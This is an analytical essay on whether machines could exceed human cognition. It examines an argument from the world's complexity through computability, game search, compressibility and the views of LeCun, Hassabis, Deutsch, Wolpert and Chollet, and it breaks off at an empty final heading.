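# Can machines surpass the brain's computational limits? The argument from a world too complex for any brain

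## The argument and the terms it uses

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and philosophers of mind have long asked whether a machine could surpass the human brain at thinking, and by how much. One argument that it could starts from the size of the world. Far more goes on in a city, a cell or an economy than anyone can hold in mind, let alone calculate with, and people cope by leaving nearly all of it out. A machine can have more memory and more speed than a person. It could therefore leave out less and, so the argument goes, understand more and choose better. Set out in steps, the argument has four premises:

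1. The world contains more than any brain can represent or compute.
2. Biology fixes the brain's capacity.
3. Nothing fixes a machine's capacity in that way.
4. More capacity yields better understanding and better decisions.

Therefore machines could exceed human cognition. This is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction of when it might happen, and it does not depend on how good any present system is.

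Premise 1 closely resembles the "big world hypothesis", which Javed and Sutton proposed in 2024 in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes their claim that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". Such an agent can neither perceive the whole state of the world nor represent the best action for every state.

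Premises 2 and 3 contrast the limits on brains with those on machines. A brain has to fit inside a skull, run on the energy from food and learn what it knows within one lifetime, whereas the owner of a computer can buy another. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the properties of digital systems that improve with more hardware: input and output speed, processing speed, working memory, the ability to move to a better computer, exact copying, and the pooling of experience among copies. Premise 3 is compatible with physical limits on machine capacity, and the same paper lists several, including the speed of light and the energy needed to erase information.

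Premise 4 takes the argument from size to skill, and it is the easiest to nod through.

### Three kinds of limit

People use the phrase "computational limit" for three different things, and extra hardware helps much with only one of them.

Some problems are uncomputable, meaning that no program can solve them, however much time and memory it has. One example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. An expert may well be able to tell for a particular program, but no program can answer correctly for every program and every input.

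A problem is intractable when a program could solve it in principle but the time or memory it needs grows too fast for any real computer. For example, a delivery driver who wants the shortest round through 20 addresses has about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders to compare, and a computer that checks a billion of them a second needs 77 years. With 25 addresses it needs almost 500 million years. A machine a thousand times faster could handle only 22 addresses in the same 77 years. Cleverer methods do far better on typical rounds, but nobody has found one that guarantees the shortest route without taking impractically long on long enough lists.

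Other limits are limits of capacity, where a task is solvable and takes little computation but exceeds the available memory or speed. An example is multiplying two twelve-digit numbers in one's head. The method taught in school takes 144 small multiplications and some adding. Most people fail to do this mentally because they lose track of the digits, but they succeed with paper.

Premises 2 and 3 are about capacity in this last sense. A larger machine can succeed where a brain fails for lack of memory or speed. It helps only slightly with intractable problems, as the two extra stops show, and not at all with uncomputable ones. Genewein and colleagues say both kinds of problem would limit any AI, however advanced. They add that limits of tractability often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well in practice. The driver, for example, rarely needs the shortest route.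 A machine may therefore beat a person at an intractable problem by finding a good answer, even when neither can find the best one.

### Positions, games and short rules

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe in American English) is a small enough game to illustrate most of the remaining terms. Two players take turns marking a three-by-three grid, one with crosses and the other with noughts, and the first to get three in a row wins.

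A state space is the set of all situations a system or game can be in. In tic-tac-toe, each of the nine squares can be empty or hold a cross or a nought, so there are 3^9 = 19,683 ways to fill the grid. Many of these can never occur in play, such as a board with five crosses and no noughts. *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game programs (Plaat, 2026), gives 5,478 possible positions, or 765 if rotations and mirror images count as the same.

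A game tree contains every possible sequence of moves in a game. In tic-tac-toe, the first player has nine squares to choose from, the opponent eight, and so on, so there are at most 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 sequences. Many games end before the board is full, so the number of valid games is only 255,168, the figure in *Generalised agent for solving higher board states of tic tac toe* (2022). That is about 47 games for every position. The tree is larger than the state space because different orders of play can lead to the same board. For example, a player who takes two opposite corners has the same two crosses whichever corner came first.

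Tree search means choosing a move by examining possible continuations. The standard procedure, minimax, works backwards from the ends of the branches and assumes that each side plays its best. Plaat gives a small example. A player can make move A, B or C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The resulting positions are worth 6, 1 and 2 to the player after move A, 3, 4 and 2 after move B, and 1, 6 and 5 after move C. The opponent will pick the reply that leaves the player with the least, so the moves are worth 1, 2 and 1, and the player should choose B, even though A and C could each lead to a 6. Running minimax on the whole of noughts and crosses shows that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

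Minimax can require a lot of computation. With w moves available at each turn and a look-ahead of d turns, it has to evaluate w^d end positions, which is already a million for ten moves and six turns. Some of these evaluations are unnecessary. In the example, once the player knows that B is worth 2, the first reply to C (worth 1) is enough to rule C out, so the other two replies don't need to be checked. An algorithm called alpha-beta skips such branches. In the best case, Plaat explains, it evaluates only about the square root of the full number of end positions, roughly a thousand instead of a million, so it can look twice as far ahead in the same time.

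That result complicates premise 4, because a better method matched what a machine a thousand times faster would have done, with no new hardware. Genewein and colleagues argue that brute-force search fails even with more computing power in practically every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, and they credit the advances to more efficient search. Searching deeper doesn't always help either. In a game too large to search to the end (chess has about 10^47 positions), a program has to stop early and score the positions it has reached by rule of thumb. Minimax selects extreme scores, which may be errors, so a deeper search can give a worse answer. This seldom happens in practice, according to Plaat, and the assumption that deeper is better has worked well for game programs. But that assumption is about particular games and scoring rules, and premise 4 extends it to everything.

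A good human player of noughts and crosses does hardly any searching. She runs down a short list and does the first thing on it that the board allows:

- complete a row of three;
- block the opponent's row;
- make a fork, which is two threats at once;
- stop the opponent's fork, if need be with a threat that forces a reply elsewhere;
- take the centre;
- take the corner opposite the opponent's;
- take any corner;
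- take any side.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, used such a list in a 1972 program. Its eight lines replace a table that gives the right move for several thousand positions, and a player who follows them never loses.

A thing is compressible if it can be described by something much shorter than a full list of its details. The exact measure is algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of symbols and then stops. Slightly simplified, the definition in *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) is K(x) = min{|c| : U(c) = x}, where x is the string, c is a program, |c| is the program's length and U is a computer that can run any program. K is very small for a million alternating zeros and ones, but almost certainly not for the results of a million coin tosses. Compression needs a pattern, and most possible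 strings have none. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 digits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten digits.

A short description can also be slow to use. The rules of chess fit on a page and, together with minimax, determine the best move in every position, yet no computer could finish the calculation. The list for noughts and crosses is both short and quick to use.

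The argument depends a great deal on how closely the world resembles noughts and crosses in this respect. No brain can list all the world's details, but it may lose little if short rules capture the ones that matter. Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, suggests thinking of concepts as "pockets of reducibility", regions of the world where such shortcuts exist; a concept like "big cats" is useful because some things are true of all big cats. AI researchers disagree about how much of the world short rules can capture. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, according to which AI models converge towards a single underlying description of reality. If the second hypothesis is right, a small mind may be able to use that description to work out the details it leaves out.

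### Better than whom?

"Exceed human cognition" needs a yardstick, and the choice changes how hard the claim is to meet.

The lowest bar is the ability of one person. Genewein and colleagues put human-level AI at roughly the level of the median individual on most cognitive tasks. Pocket calculators passed that bar in arithmetic long ago, but few people draw large conclusions from this, since anyone can use a calculator.

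A large group of people, with their instruments, libraries and division of labour, is far harder to beat than a single brain. The DeepMind paper reserves the word "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms such a group on virtually all tasks, which excludes programs that excel at a single game. To keep the standard fixed, it compares the system with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the tools of 2010. Without a limit on their tools, people could meet any standard by first building a superintelligence and then asking it for the answer.

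The best possible performance lies beyond both. The usual formal ideal for intelligence in general is AIXI, a hypothetical agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It considers every computable world it might be in, gives simpler worlds more weight, revises the weights as observations come in, and uses them to plan. No agent gets more reward on average over those weighted worlds, although others can do better in particular ones. AIXI is uncomputable, so real machines can at most approach it.

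For a single task, the ideal is often easier to state. The headroom is the gap between that ideal and the best human performance. In noughts and crosses the headroom is zero, because a careful ten-year-old already plays perfectly and no machine, however large, will beat her.

### What the first premise leaves open

Premise 1 alone therefore supports the argument less than it seems to. If a brain cannot represent the whole world, something else may be able to do better, but it does not follow that a machine can, and machines cannot represent the whole world either. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he can hold entirely in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect, so whatever she is made of, she is smaller than that world and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it.

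Lewandowski and colleagues prove a version of this. They treat the world as a vast computation that can run any program and in which each spot changes according to its immediate surroundings. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. An agent is a finite patch of such a world, constrained by its finite number of internal states. This holds whatever the agent's size, so even a machine a million times larger than a brain would leave out nearly all of the world.

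Extra capacity may not improve performance if the problem grows with it. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) models a decision-maker with limited memory who has to learn which of many possible states is the true one. In the paper's "small worlds", the best learner's losses shrink to zero as memory and the number of states grow together. In its "big worlds", memory per state does not grow, the learner ignores almost all the states, and under one further assumption the losses eventually rise even though total memory has increased. Javed and Sutton expect something similar in practice, because as computers improve, the world that contains them becomes more complex too. This doesn't favour the brain, because a system that can add capacity at least has a chance of keeping up as the world gets harder, while a brain has to rely on better ideas and better tools.

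Some people think that humans with tools are already near the ceiling. They dispute premise 2, because tools add capacity that biology did not supply, and premise 4, because more capacity helps little near a ceiling. Others think that the brain does something no computer can do, and they deny that premise 3 is about the right sort of capacity. Estimates of how much brains and machines compute bear on premises 2 and 3. Theorems about what no finite system can compute show how much of the excess in premise 1 is also beyond machines. The record of game programs bears on premise 4, as does the debate over whether that record generalizes to the rest of the world.

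## The case that the world exceeds every brain and machines can take in more of it

Herbert Simon, co-author of the noughts-and-crosses program, gave economists the term "bounded rationality" for how people cope with problems that are too big for them. He argued that nobody has the time, the information or the powers of calculation to compare all their options and pick the best, as economists had usually assumed people do. Someone looking for a flat views a few and takes the first that is good enough. Even if she reasons without mistakes, she may miss the best flat in the city.

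The big world hypothesis makes a similar claim about every learner, including machines. Lewandowski and colleagues explain what this implies for how a learner should behave. In a small world, a learner can find the best way to act, store it and stop learning. In a big world, the best way to act doesn't fit in the learner's memory, so it does better to keep adjusting a rough solution to its current situation. Researchers call this tracking. It is like a walker with only one sheet of paper mapping the valley she is in, then erasing the map when she reaches the next pass.

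Researchers who study such learners usually impose the limit by hand, for example by capping the learner's memory or energy. The cap is arbitrary, and it rules out making the system bigger, which has been a major source of progress in AI. Without a cap, a large enough agent outgrows the world in the usual set-up, because that world has a fixed size. Lewandowski and colleagues avoid both problems by making their agent, a rule-following device called an automaton, part of the world it acts in. They prove that this agent faces the same situation as one that sees only part of a world with infinitely many states, so it can't outgrow that world however large it becomes.

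Such an agent still gains something from extra capacity. The paper defines a quantity called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex and yet predictable from its past experience. It proves that capacity limits interactivity, which favours larger machines, and that an agent can use its capacity either for more complex behaviour or for better prediction. In experiments on an artificial task, deep linear networks, a simple kind of neural network, sustained more interactivity as they grew. Deep nonlinear networks, the kind behind almost all modern AI, struggled to sustain it, even though they can represent many relationships that linear ones can't. Interactivity is not the same as usefulness, so the result is little evidence about practical skill, but it does show that a system can have a higher limit and fail to get near it.

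### Is human intelligence general?

If every learner is small compared with the world, people can be good at only a selection of what there is to learn. In December 2025, two well-known AI researchers argued in public about how narrow that selection is. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his view that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because the brain lacks the speed and memory to search through a game tree.

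LeCun makes the same point in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, noting that a 30-dollar gadget can beat most of us at chess. He adds that mathematicians could once make a career of filling in tables of logarithms, a job computers now do far better.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, developed these remarks into a fuller argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They write that people who call human intelligence general may mean either that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, moving about and recognising what she sees, or that a person can train for any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. In their view, both claims measure generality by the things humans happen to do. Evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, and they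 adapt very well to tasks of that sort and poorly to many others. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, shows how far human adaptation can go, but the authors argue that he is good at chess only by comparison with other people.

This is a fair point about chess, where there was clearly a lot of room to improve on the best human, but it is harder to say how many other tasks are like it. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easy for computers and walking is hard, while the reverse is true for people. If evolution specialised the brain for walking, seeing and handling objects, then those are the tasks on which it should be hardest for a machine to beat us, and we can infer little about them from a victory at chess.

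Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence means acting well in every computable environment, which nobody claims people can do. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in whatever it is learning, but claimed that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, with an unlimited tape for memory. It is universal, meaning that it can carry out any computation that any computer can, given enough time and memory.

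Hassabis also used the chess example to point out what human brains can do. Carlsen has limited memory and time, so naturally he isn't perfect, but brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that even if brains are approximately universal, which they think is far from obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. The two sides are largely talking about different things. Hassabis is right that a person with enough time and paper could work through a chess program's calculations by hand. But if the program needs a billion elementary steps to choose a move, a person doing one step a second would take about 32 years, so LeCun is right that she would lose the game.

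Universality therefore makes the brain and the computer equal in one respect but doesn't change the difference in their resources. The physicist David Deutsch draws much more from universality than Hassabis does here. Hassabis and LeCun disagree about how to describe people, but neither doubts that machines can catch up. LeCun told Manyika he has no doubt that they will one day match humans in all domains, including science.

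### Counting what a brain can compute

LeCun had quantified how narrow human intelligence is in an earlier interview, *Yann LeCun*, on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The optic nerve carries signals from the eye to the brain through about a million fibres. He treats each fibre as either on or off, and supposes that the brain has to learn to recognise some set of patterns, answering yes to those and no to all others. His estimate depends on how many such yes-or-no functions there are.

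Three fibres, each either on or off, can form 2^3 = 8 patterns. A function assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible functions. In general, n fibres allow 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) functions. For the million fibres of the optic nerve, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) functions, and the exponent alone has more than 300,000 digits.

Suppose that a complete description of a brain takes 10^15 bits. This is a round assumption, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were very far off. There are at most 2^(10^15) descriptions of that length, and each specifies at most one function of the signals in the nerve, so all possible brains of this size can compute no more than 2^(10^15) functions between them. That exponent has 16 digits, while the exponent in the number of all possible functions of those signals has over 300,000. LeCun called the share that the visual cortex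 can compute a "tiny, tiny, tiny" sliver and concluded that we are "ridiculously specialized".

The arithmetic is sound, but it applies equally to machines, so it shows that every finite system is specialised. A machine with 10^120 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, could realise at most 2^(10^120) functions, which is still a vanishing share of the total. To be able to learn every possible function of n fibres, a system would need at least one bit per input pattern, or 2^n bits. The brain, with 10^15 bits, could therefore handle at most 49 fibres, and the impossible 10^120-bit machine could handle at most 398, both far short of a million.

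A defender of the argument could reply that the comparison with the total is irrelevant, because the claim was only that the machine can realise enormously more functions than the brain. This is true, but it matters only if some of the extra functions are worth having, which the count doesn't show. A yes-or-no function can be written as a string of binary digits, one for each pattern, and hardly any long strings are compressible. Nearly all the functions the brain misses are therefore like lists of coin tosses, with no rule connecting one answer to the next, and nobody would gain anything by learning them. Detecting whether a picture contains a face is a very unusual function by comparison, and the brain computes it well.

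LeCun suggested in the same interview that people may be poor judges of what lacks a pattern. Physicists describe a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature. They use the word "entropy" for what they don't know about the individual molecules, which people experience as heat. LeCun said there may be strong structure in how those molecules move that we are not wired to perceive, but he offered no evidence for it. His interviewer, Lex Fridman, had objected that the brain is impressively good at adapting. LeCun answered that people think their intelligence is general because they can't imagine tasks outside their own comprehension.

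LeCun's other example is more useful because it concerns a pattern that we know exists. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order, so all the information from the eye still reaches the brain. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other children, because neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, and signals from neighbouring points in the world would now arrive far apart. Nobody has done the experiment, so this is an expert's prediction. With enough pictures, a computer could work out the original order using simple statistics. Neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so fibres whose signals tend to match must belong close together.

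The convolutional networks that LeCun helped to develop also assume that neighbouring points belong together, so they would fail on a scrambled picture too. But an engineer can unscramble the input first, or use a network that makes no such assumption and accept that it will learn ordinary pictures less efficiently. The brain, by contrast, has to work with the wiring it grew. Our ability to redesign machines is a better reason than anything in the count to think that they could go further.

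Goldfeder and colleagues reach a similar position from the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning method works best for every problem. They also point out that a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. So they advise researchers to give up on generality and aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, an AI that can learn to beat humans at anything important they do and can also learn skills they lack. On their account, a machine will be as specialised as we are, but its makers can choose what it specialises in and change that later.

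The theorem has the same weakness as the count. It gives every possible problem equal weight, and most possible problems have no pattern to learn. AIXI, the ideal agent, avoids this weakness by giving simpler worlds more weight. If the real world is also fairly orderly, a single method may do well on most of what people care about, and the case for specialising would then rest on the cost of energy and hardware.

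### Six things a machine's owner can improve

None of this shows that machines have more room to grow than brains do. Genewein and colleagues give the fullest list of reasons to think they do. They argue that digital systems have advantages because an AI is a program whose code is fully known, so any sufficiently powerful computer can run it. Six advantages follow, and all of them grow with better hardware.

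One advantage machines have over brains is faster input and output. At 250 words a minute, a person needs almost seven hours to read a book of 100,000 words. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, can take in several books in seconds. With suitable sensors, an AI could also receive far more information about the world than human eyes and ears can.

Machines can speed up their internal processing in two ways. Faster chips let a system finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, and more chips let it examine more alternatives at once. The authors expect diminishing returns from both, but still count the speedup as a major advantage because nobody can speed up a brain.

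Memory is perhaps the advantage most relevant to the claim that the world doesn't fit into a brain. People can keep only about seven items in working memory at once. In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) calls this limit striking because so many simple machines surpass it. Genewein and colleagues add that present AI systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and doubt that this is anywhere near the upper limit.

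The other three advantages arise because a program is separate from the machine that runs it. An AI can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running, or spread itself over several. Its operators can copy it exactly, including everything it has learned. A hospital that wants a second surgeon has to wait years for someone to train, whereas the owner of a trained AI can start a thousand copies and switch them off when the work is done. More copies do not make any one of them more intelligent, as the authors acknowledge, but a large organisation of copies might achieve much more than one could.

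Copies of a neural network can also pool what they learn. When a network learns from an example, it calculates a small correction to each of its internal numbers. Identical copies can work on different examples, average their corrections and all apply the result, so each copy benefits from the others' examples. People have to put their experience into words, and the listener has to rebuild it from them, losing information at both steps. Machines can lose information too. Genewein and colleagues note that a record of somebody else's actions may not be enough to learn how to decide, because it can leave out what caused what. They also list continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning among the practical weaknesses of current models. Copies routinely pool what they learn during training, but a system that keeps learning reliably from everything its copies do in the world is still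 some way off.

By one estimate, computing power per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over the last decade, and spending on hardware by about 2.5. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so the same result needs a third of the computation. Together these give a yearly increase of 11.25 times in "effective compute", rounded down to tenfold, with a good deal of uncertainty. Ten more years at the tenfold rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Spending can't keep growing like this indefinitely, and the gain from algorithms comes from better methods, which would help a machine of any size. But even the improvement in hardware alone would multiply computing power per dollar by nearly 60 over the decade, while the brain would stay as it is.

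This is good support for the premise that biology does not limit machines. It also partly answers the objection that people can use computers too. Genewein and colleagues agree that faster computers will let people collect and process more data, but they think AI systems will gain much more, because people will still read the output no faster than before.

### Taking in more and leaving out the right things

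Taking in more input may have a drawback. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence that the slowness of human communication is partly a strength. People can process much more information than they can take in or pass on, so to understand each other they have to build rich inner models of the world and of other people, and summarize things in concepts. A machine that can transmit everything doesn't have to do this, so it may never form such concepts, or may form quite different ones. Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human writing do seem to pick up human concepts to some degree, but they leave open whether that is enough.

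LeCun also thinks that good thinking depends on leaving things out, but he is more hopeful about what this means for machines. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, its temperature and the amount of gas, and ignores the position and speed of every molecule. Quantum field theory could in principle describe his conversation with Manyika, but the measurements and calculations would be absurdly large, so people use psychology instead. For centuries astronomers needed complicated rules to predict the apparent backward motion of some planets. The reason became obvious once they took the Earth to be another planet going round the Sun, which required a better description but not a larger brain.

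Examples like these count against the simplest version of the argument, in which a mind understands more just by holding more detail. A stronger version is that, between a complete list of details and a law that fits on one line, there may be descriptions that leave out nearly everything and are still too long for a person to keep in mind. LeCun's candidates for such descriptions include organelles, whole cells, and the chemical pathways inside cells, which he describes as "too complex for a single human to understand". He hopes that AI can learn to predict them. He also mentions work by Shirley Ho at the Flatiron Institute on simulating the early universe. Simulating the whole in detail is not feasible, but a neural network can learn how a small cube behaves overall from a detailed simulation of it, and researchers can then put together many such cubes using much less computation.

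If much of the world is like a cell in this respect, memory and speed would bring real understanding, or at least predictive power, that unaided brains can't have. LeCun treats this as an open question. He calls protein structure prediction major progress and notes that the models that do it are highly specialised.

### Truths that nobody can conceive

The argument so far is that people can't hold enough of the world in mind. David Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether there are also things people can't even conceive of. A paramecium, a single-celled organism that lives in ponds, has no concept of a question, let alone answers to our questions about physics. Wolpert wonders whether we might lack something equally basic that is needed to fully understand physical reality.

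He separates this from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had 90 million years ago, but everyone can understand what it would mean to know. He also sets aside the theorems about what mathematics cannot prove, because mathematicians can state those limits.

He naturally can't give an example, so his reasons are indirect. Brain tissue uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ, so our ancestors should have evolved only as much of it as they needed. If a complete science requires a mental ability that neither helped them on the savanna nor came as a by-product of one that did, then we don't have it. The reasoning is valid, but it depends on there being such an ability, and the by-products have turned out to be extensive enough to include the ability to do quantum physics.

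Wolpert also argues that billions of other species have existed and, as far as we can tell, none of them could understand the whole of reality. Laplace's rule of succession says that if something has been true in all n cases so far, the probability that it will be true in the next one is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With billions of cases, the rule makes it practically certain that humans can't understand the whole of reality either. Wolpert admits that the argument is crude, but the problem is more serious, because the same reasoning would show with equal confidence that humans can't do calculus.

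Wolpert's most interesting reason is that all of mathematics, and so all of physics, consists of finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. Human language has the same form, and it developed for talking around a campfire. He finds it suspicious that the tool we happened to have is also the one needed to describe all of reality. An ant that could think only in scent trails might conclude that the universe consists of scent trails. Writing, computers and other aids have greatly extended what people can do, but he thinks it isn't clear that they have added any wholly new kind of thinking.

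Wolpert expects that our successors, whether biological or artificial, will probably be able to conceive of more than we can, and that they will arrive within 50 to 100 years. We could then ask them. But his own reasoning casts doubt on whether artificial successors could conceive of more. A digital computer works only with finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet. If that form confines human thought, it also confines every existing computer. Wolpert mentions possible machines that go beyond ordinary computation, but no one has built one.

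His AI example has a similar problem. He imagines AI systems that make binding agreements with each other in the form of programs. He correctly points out that people have no general method for predicting what such programs will do, but the AI systems have no such method either.

A machine might still arrive, by ordinary computation, at truths too large for a person to grasp, perhaps a proof with a billion steps. A person, unlike a paramecium, can follow instructions, and so could check every step by hand given enough time. If checking every step counts as understanding the proof, then we could in principle understand anything a computer can work out. But if understanding means seeing how all the steps fit together, a long enough proof may be beyond any human being, while a machine with more memory might still understand it.

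## The case that people with tools are already near the ceiling

Anyone who can follow instructions could check a billion-step proof by hand, given enough time. Some thinkers conclude that people have no limit that matters in practice, or that a machine would face about the same limits we do. At least three arguments lead to this conclusion, and any one could fail without weakening the others. The physicist David Deutsch addresses what a mind can understand at all, the AI researcher François Chollet addresses how much a mind can learn from a given amount of experience, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor address how well anyone can do at particular tasks.

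### Understanding anything, eventually

Deutsch makes his case in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), partly in answer to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If no amount of speed or memory would be enough, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch regards as little better than an appeal to the supernatural.

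This view rests on two claims of universality. The first is about computation, and Hassabis also relied on it when he called brains approximate Turing machines. A person with enough paper can follow any program, and any other mind made of matter presumably runs some program, so she could carry out every step of its thinking. The second claim is about explanation. Deutsch thinks people are the only known animals that can create explanations, meaning accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does. He also thinks a mind with this ability can in principle explain anything that has an explanation. He therefore believes a person differs in kind from a chimpanzee but not from any machine that might come later. In his view, an AI that created explanations would also be a person, though it might think much faster.

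Deutsch's argument needs both claims, but only the one about computation is well supported. The claim about explanation is a conjecture, and he admits that nobody understands creativity well enough to program it. A clerk who works through a chess program by hand can follow every instruction without knowing why the chosen move is good, so the ability to run any program doesn't guarantee understanding. In favour of the conjecture, people have worked out how stars burn, which no chimpanzee civilisation would ever do, and nobody has named a comparable feat that a machine could manage and humanity never could. But people might not recognise such a feat if it existed, and a few centuries of science is a short record to support a universal claim.

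Even if Deutsch is right, a problem that people can solve "in principle" can take a very long time to solve. The person who needed 32 years to work out one chess move by hand might need a billion years for a harder problem, which puts the answer out of reach in practice.

Deutsch would have her write a program and let the computer run it, rather than do the work by hand. That answer works well for any task a person can specify completely and hand over. It works much less well for thinking up explanations, because a tool that did that would, on Deutsch's own account, be another mind. A student who sends homework to a mathematician gets the solution but hasn't solved the problem. Whether people with tools can keep up with machines therefore depends on what counts as a tool, because they keep up by definition if thinking machines are included.

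### Learning as much as the evidence allows

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (what it knows or assumes before it starts), its experience and how hard it is to generalize from past situations to future ones. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) defines it more simply as the speed at which a system acquires skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needs to acquire them.

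Sample efficiency is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill. If two beginners start with the same knowledge and reach the same club standard at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 1,000, the first has ten times the sample efficiency. A program that beats them both after ten million practice games has far more skill, but by Chollet's measure it may well have less intelligence. He divides by experience and priors because enough of either can produce any level of skill, even without any ability to cope with something new.

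Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could build tests on, and he doesn't claim that this is the only correct one. A speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of it. That seems about right, so a limit on the ratio need not limit everything people call intelligence.

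In March 2026 Chollet applied this definition to the future of AI, in posts that the economics writer Noah Smith quotes on the blog Noahpinion. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," Chollet wrote. He compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference. He added that smart humans "aren't quite at the optimal bound yet on an individual level".

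A ratio of this kind does have an optimum, because a given amount of experience contains limited information. Suppose a coin is equally likely to have any degree of bias, and it lands heads seven times and tails three times. The general form of the rule of succession gives the probability of another head after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), which here is 8/12, or two in three. No other way of using those ten throws does better on average. A larger brain would give the same answer and could improve on it only by seeing more throws.

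Chollet is right that there is a bound, but people could be close to it or far below it. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2017, illustrates the gap with methods of prediction. A rule that always gives heads a probability of 0.73 is ideal for one particular coin. The rule of succession learns the bias of any coin, but if the throws go head, tail, tail, head, tail, tail, it learns only that a third of them are heads. A person sees the pattern and predicts each throw almost with certainty. Solomonoff induction, AIXI's uncomputable prediction method, ranks above the person and would pick up any pattern that a short enough program can produce. MIRI doesn't estimate how far above us it is, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the distance in general, since nobody can run it for comparison.

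Chollet gives no such measurement in the posts that Smith quotes. The nearest evidence is his series of ARC tests, designed to compare how efficiently people and machines deal with unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, introduces the latest version in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test consists of small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and even the aim. They score higher the fewer moves they need. Human testers could solve all the games. The best AI systems scored below 1 per cent in March 2026, but by September the Foundation had measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up.

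In *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet told Fast Company Middle East that models were lost in a game unlike any they had seen, whereas "a human is never lost". The test is good evidence that people learned such games much more efficiently than the machines of early 2026 did. It can't show that people are near the optimum, because it measures machines against people. A machine beats the test by matching the number of moves people need, and nobody knows how few an ideal learner would need. The designers also kept a game only if outside testers did well enough at it, so a perfect human record is partly a result of how they chose the games.

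The definition similarly favours people. In the 2019 paper, Chollet weights each task by its value and says that a test of human-like intelligence should give no weight to tasks irrelevant to human experience. That is sensible for a test of human-like AI. But if we measure intelligence only on tasks that people care about and have practised, people will look closer to the ceiling than they are. Chollet made a similar point in the essay that MIRI answered, where he called human intelligence "specialized in the problem of being human".

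Smith suggested a more modest version of the idea a year before Chollet's posts. He proposed that people may be extremely specialised in a few kinds of thinking, such as drawing patterns from sparse data and forming judgements, and close to the maximum only in those. He says the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman on mathematics but would sound like a fairly smart normal person on where to get lunch. On this view, AI may surpass Tao at mathematics and never choose a restaurant much better than a thoughtful friend does. This is plausible, but it may show only that the friend and the AI both lack information about the cooks that night.

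People could also learn with near-optimal efficiency and still have a lot of room to gain skill. Chollet's formal scheme defines optimal skill, the best that any program could achieve at a task, separately from the efficiency of learning. People who ask whether machines could exceed us usually care about the level of skill. In chess, for example, someone may learn as much from each game as anyone could and still lose to a program that has played a million times more games.

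### What a notebook doesn't add

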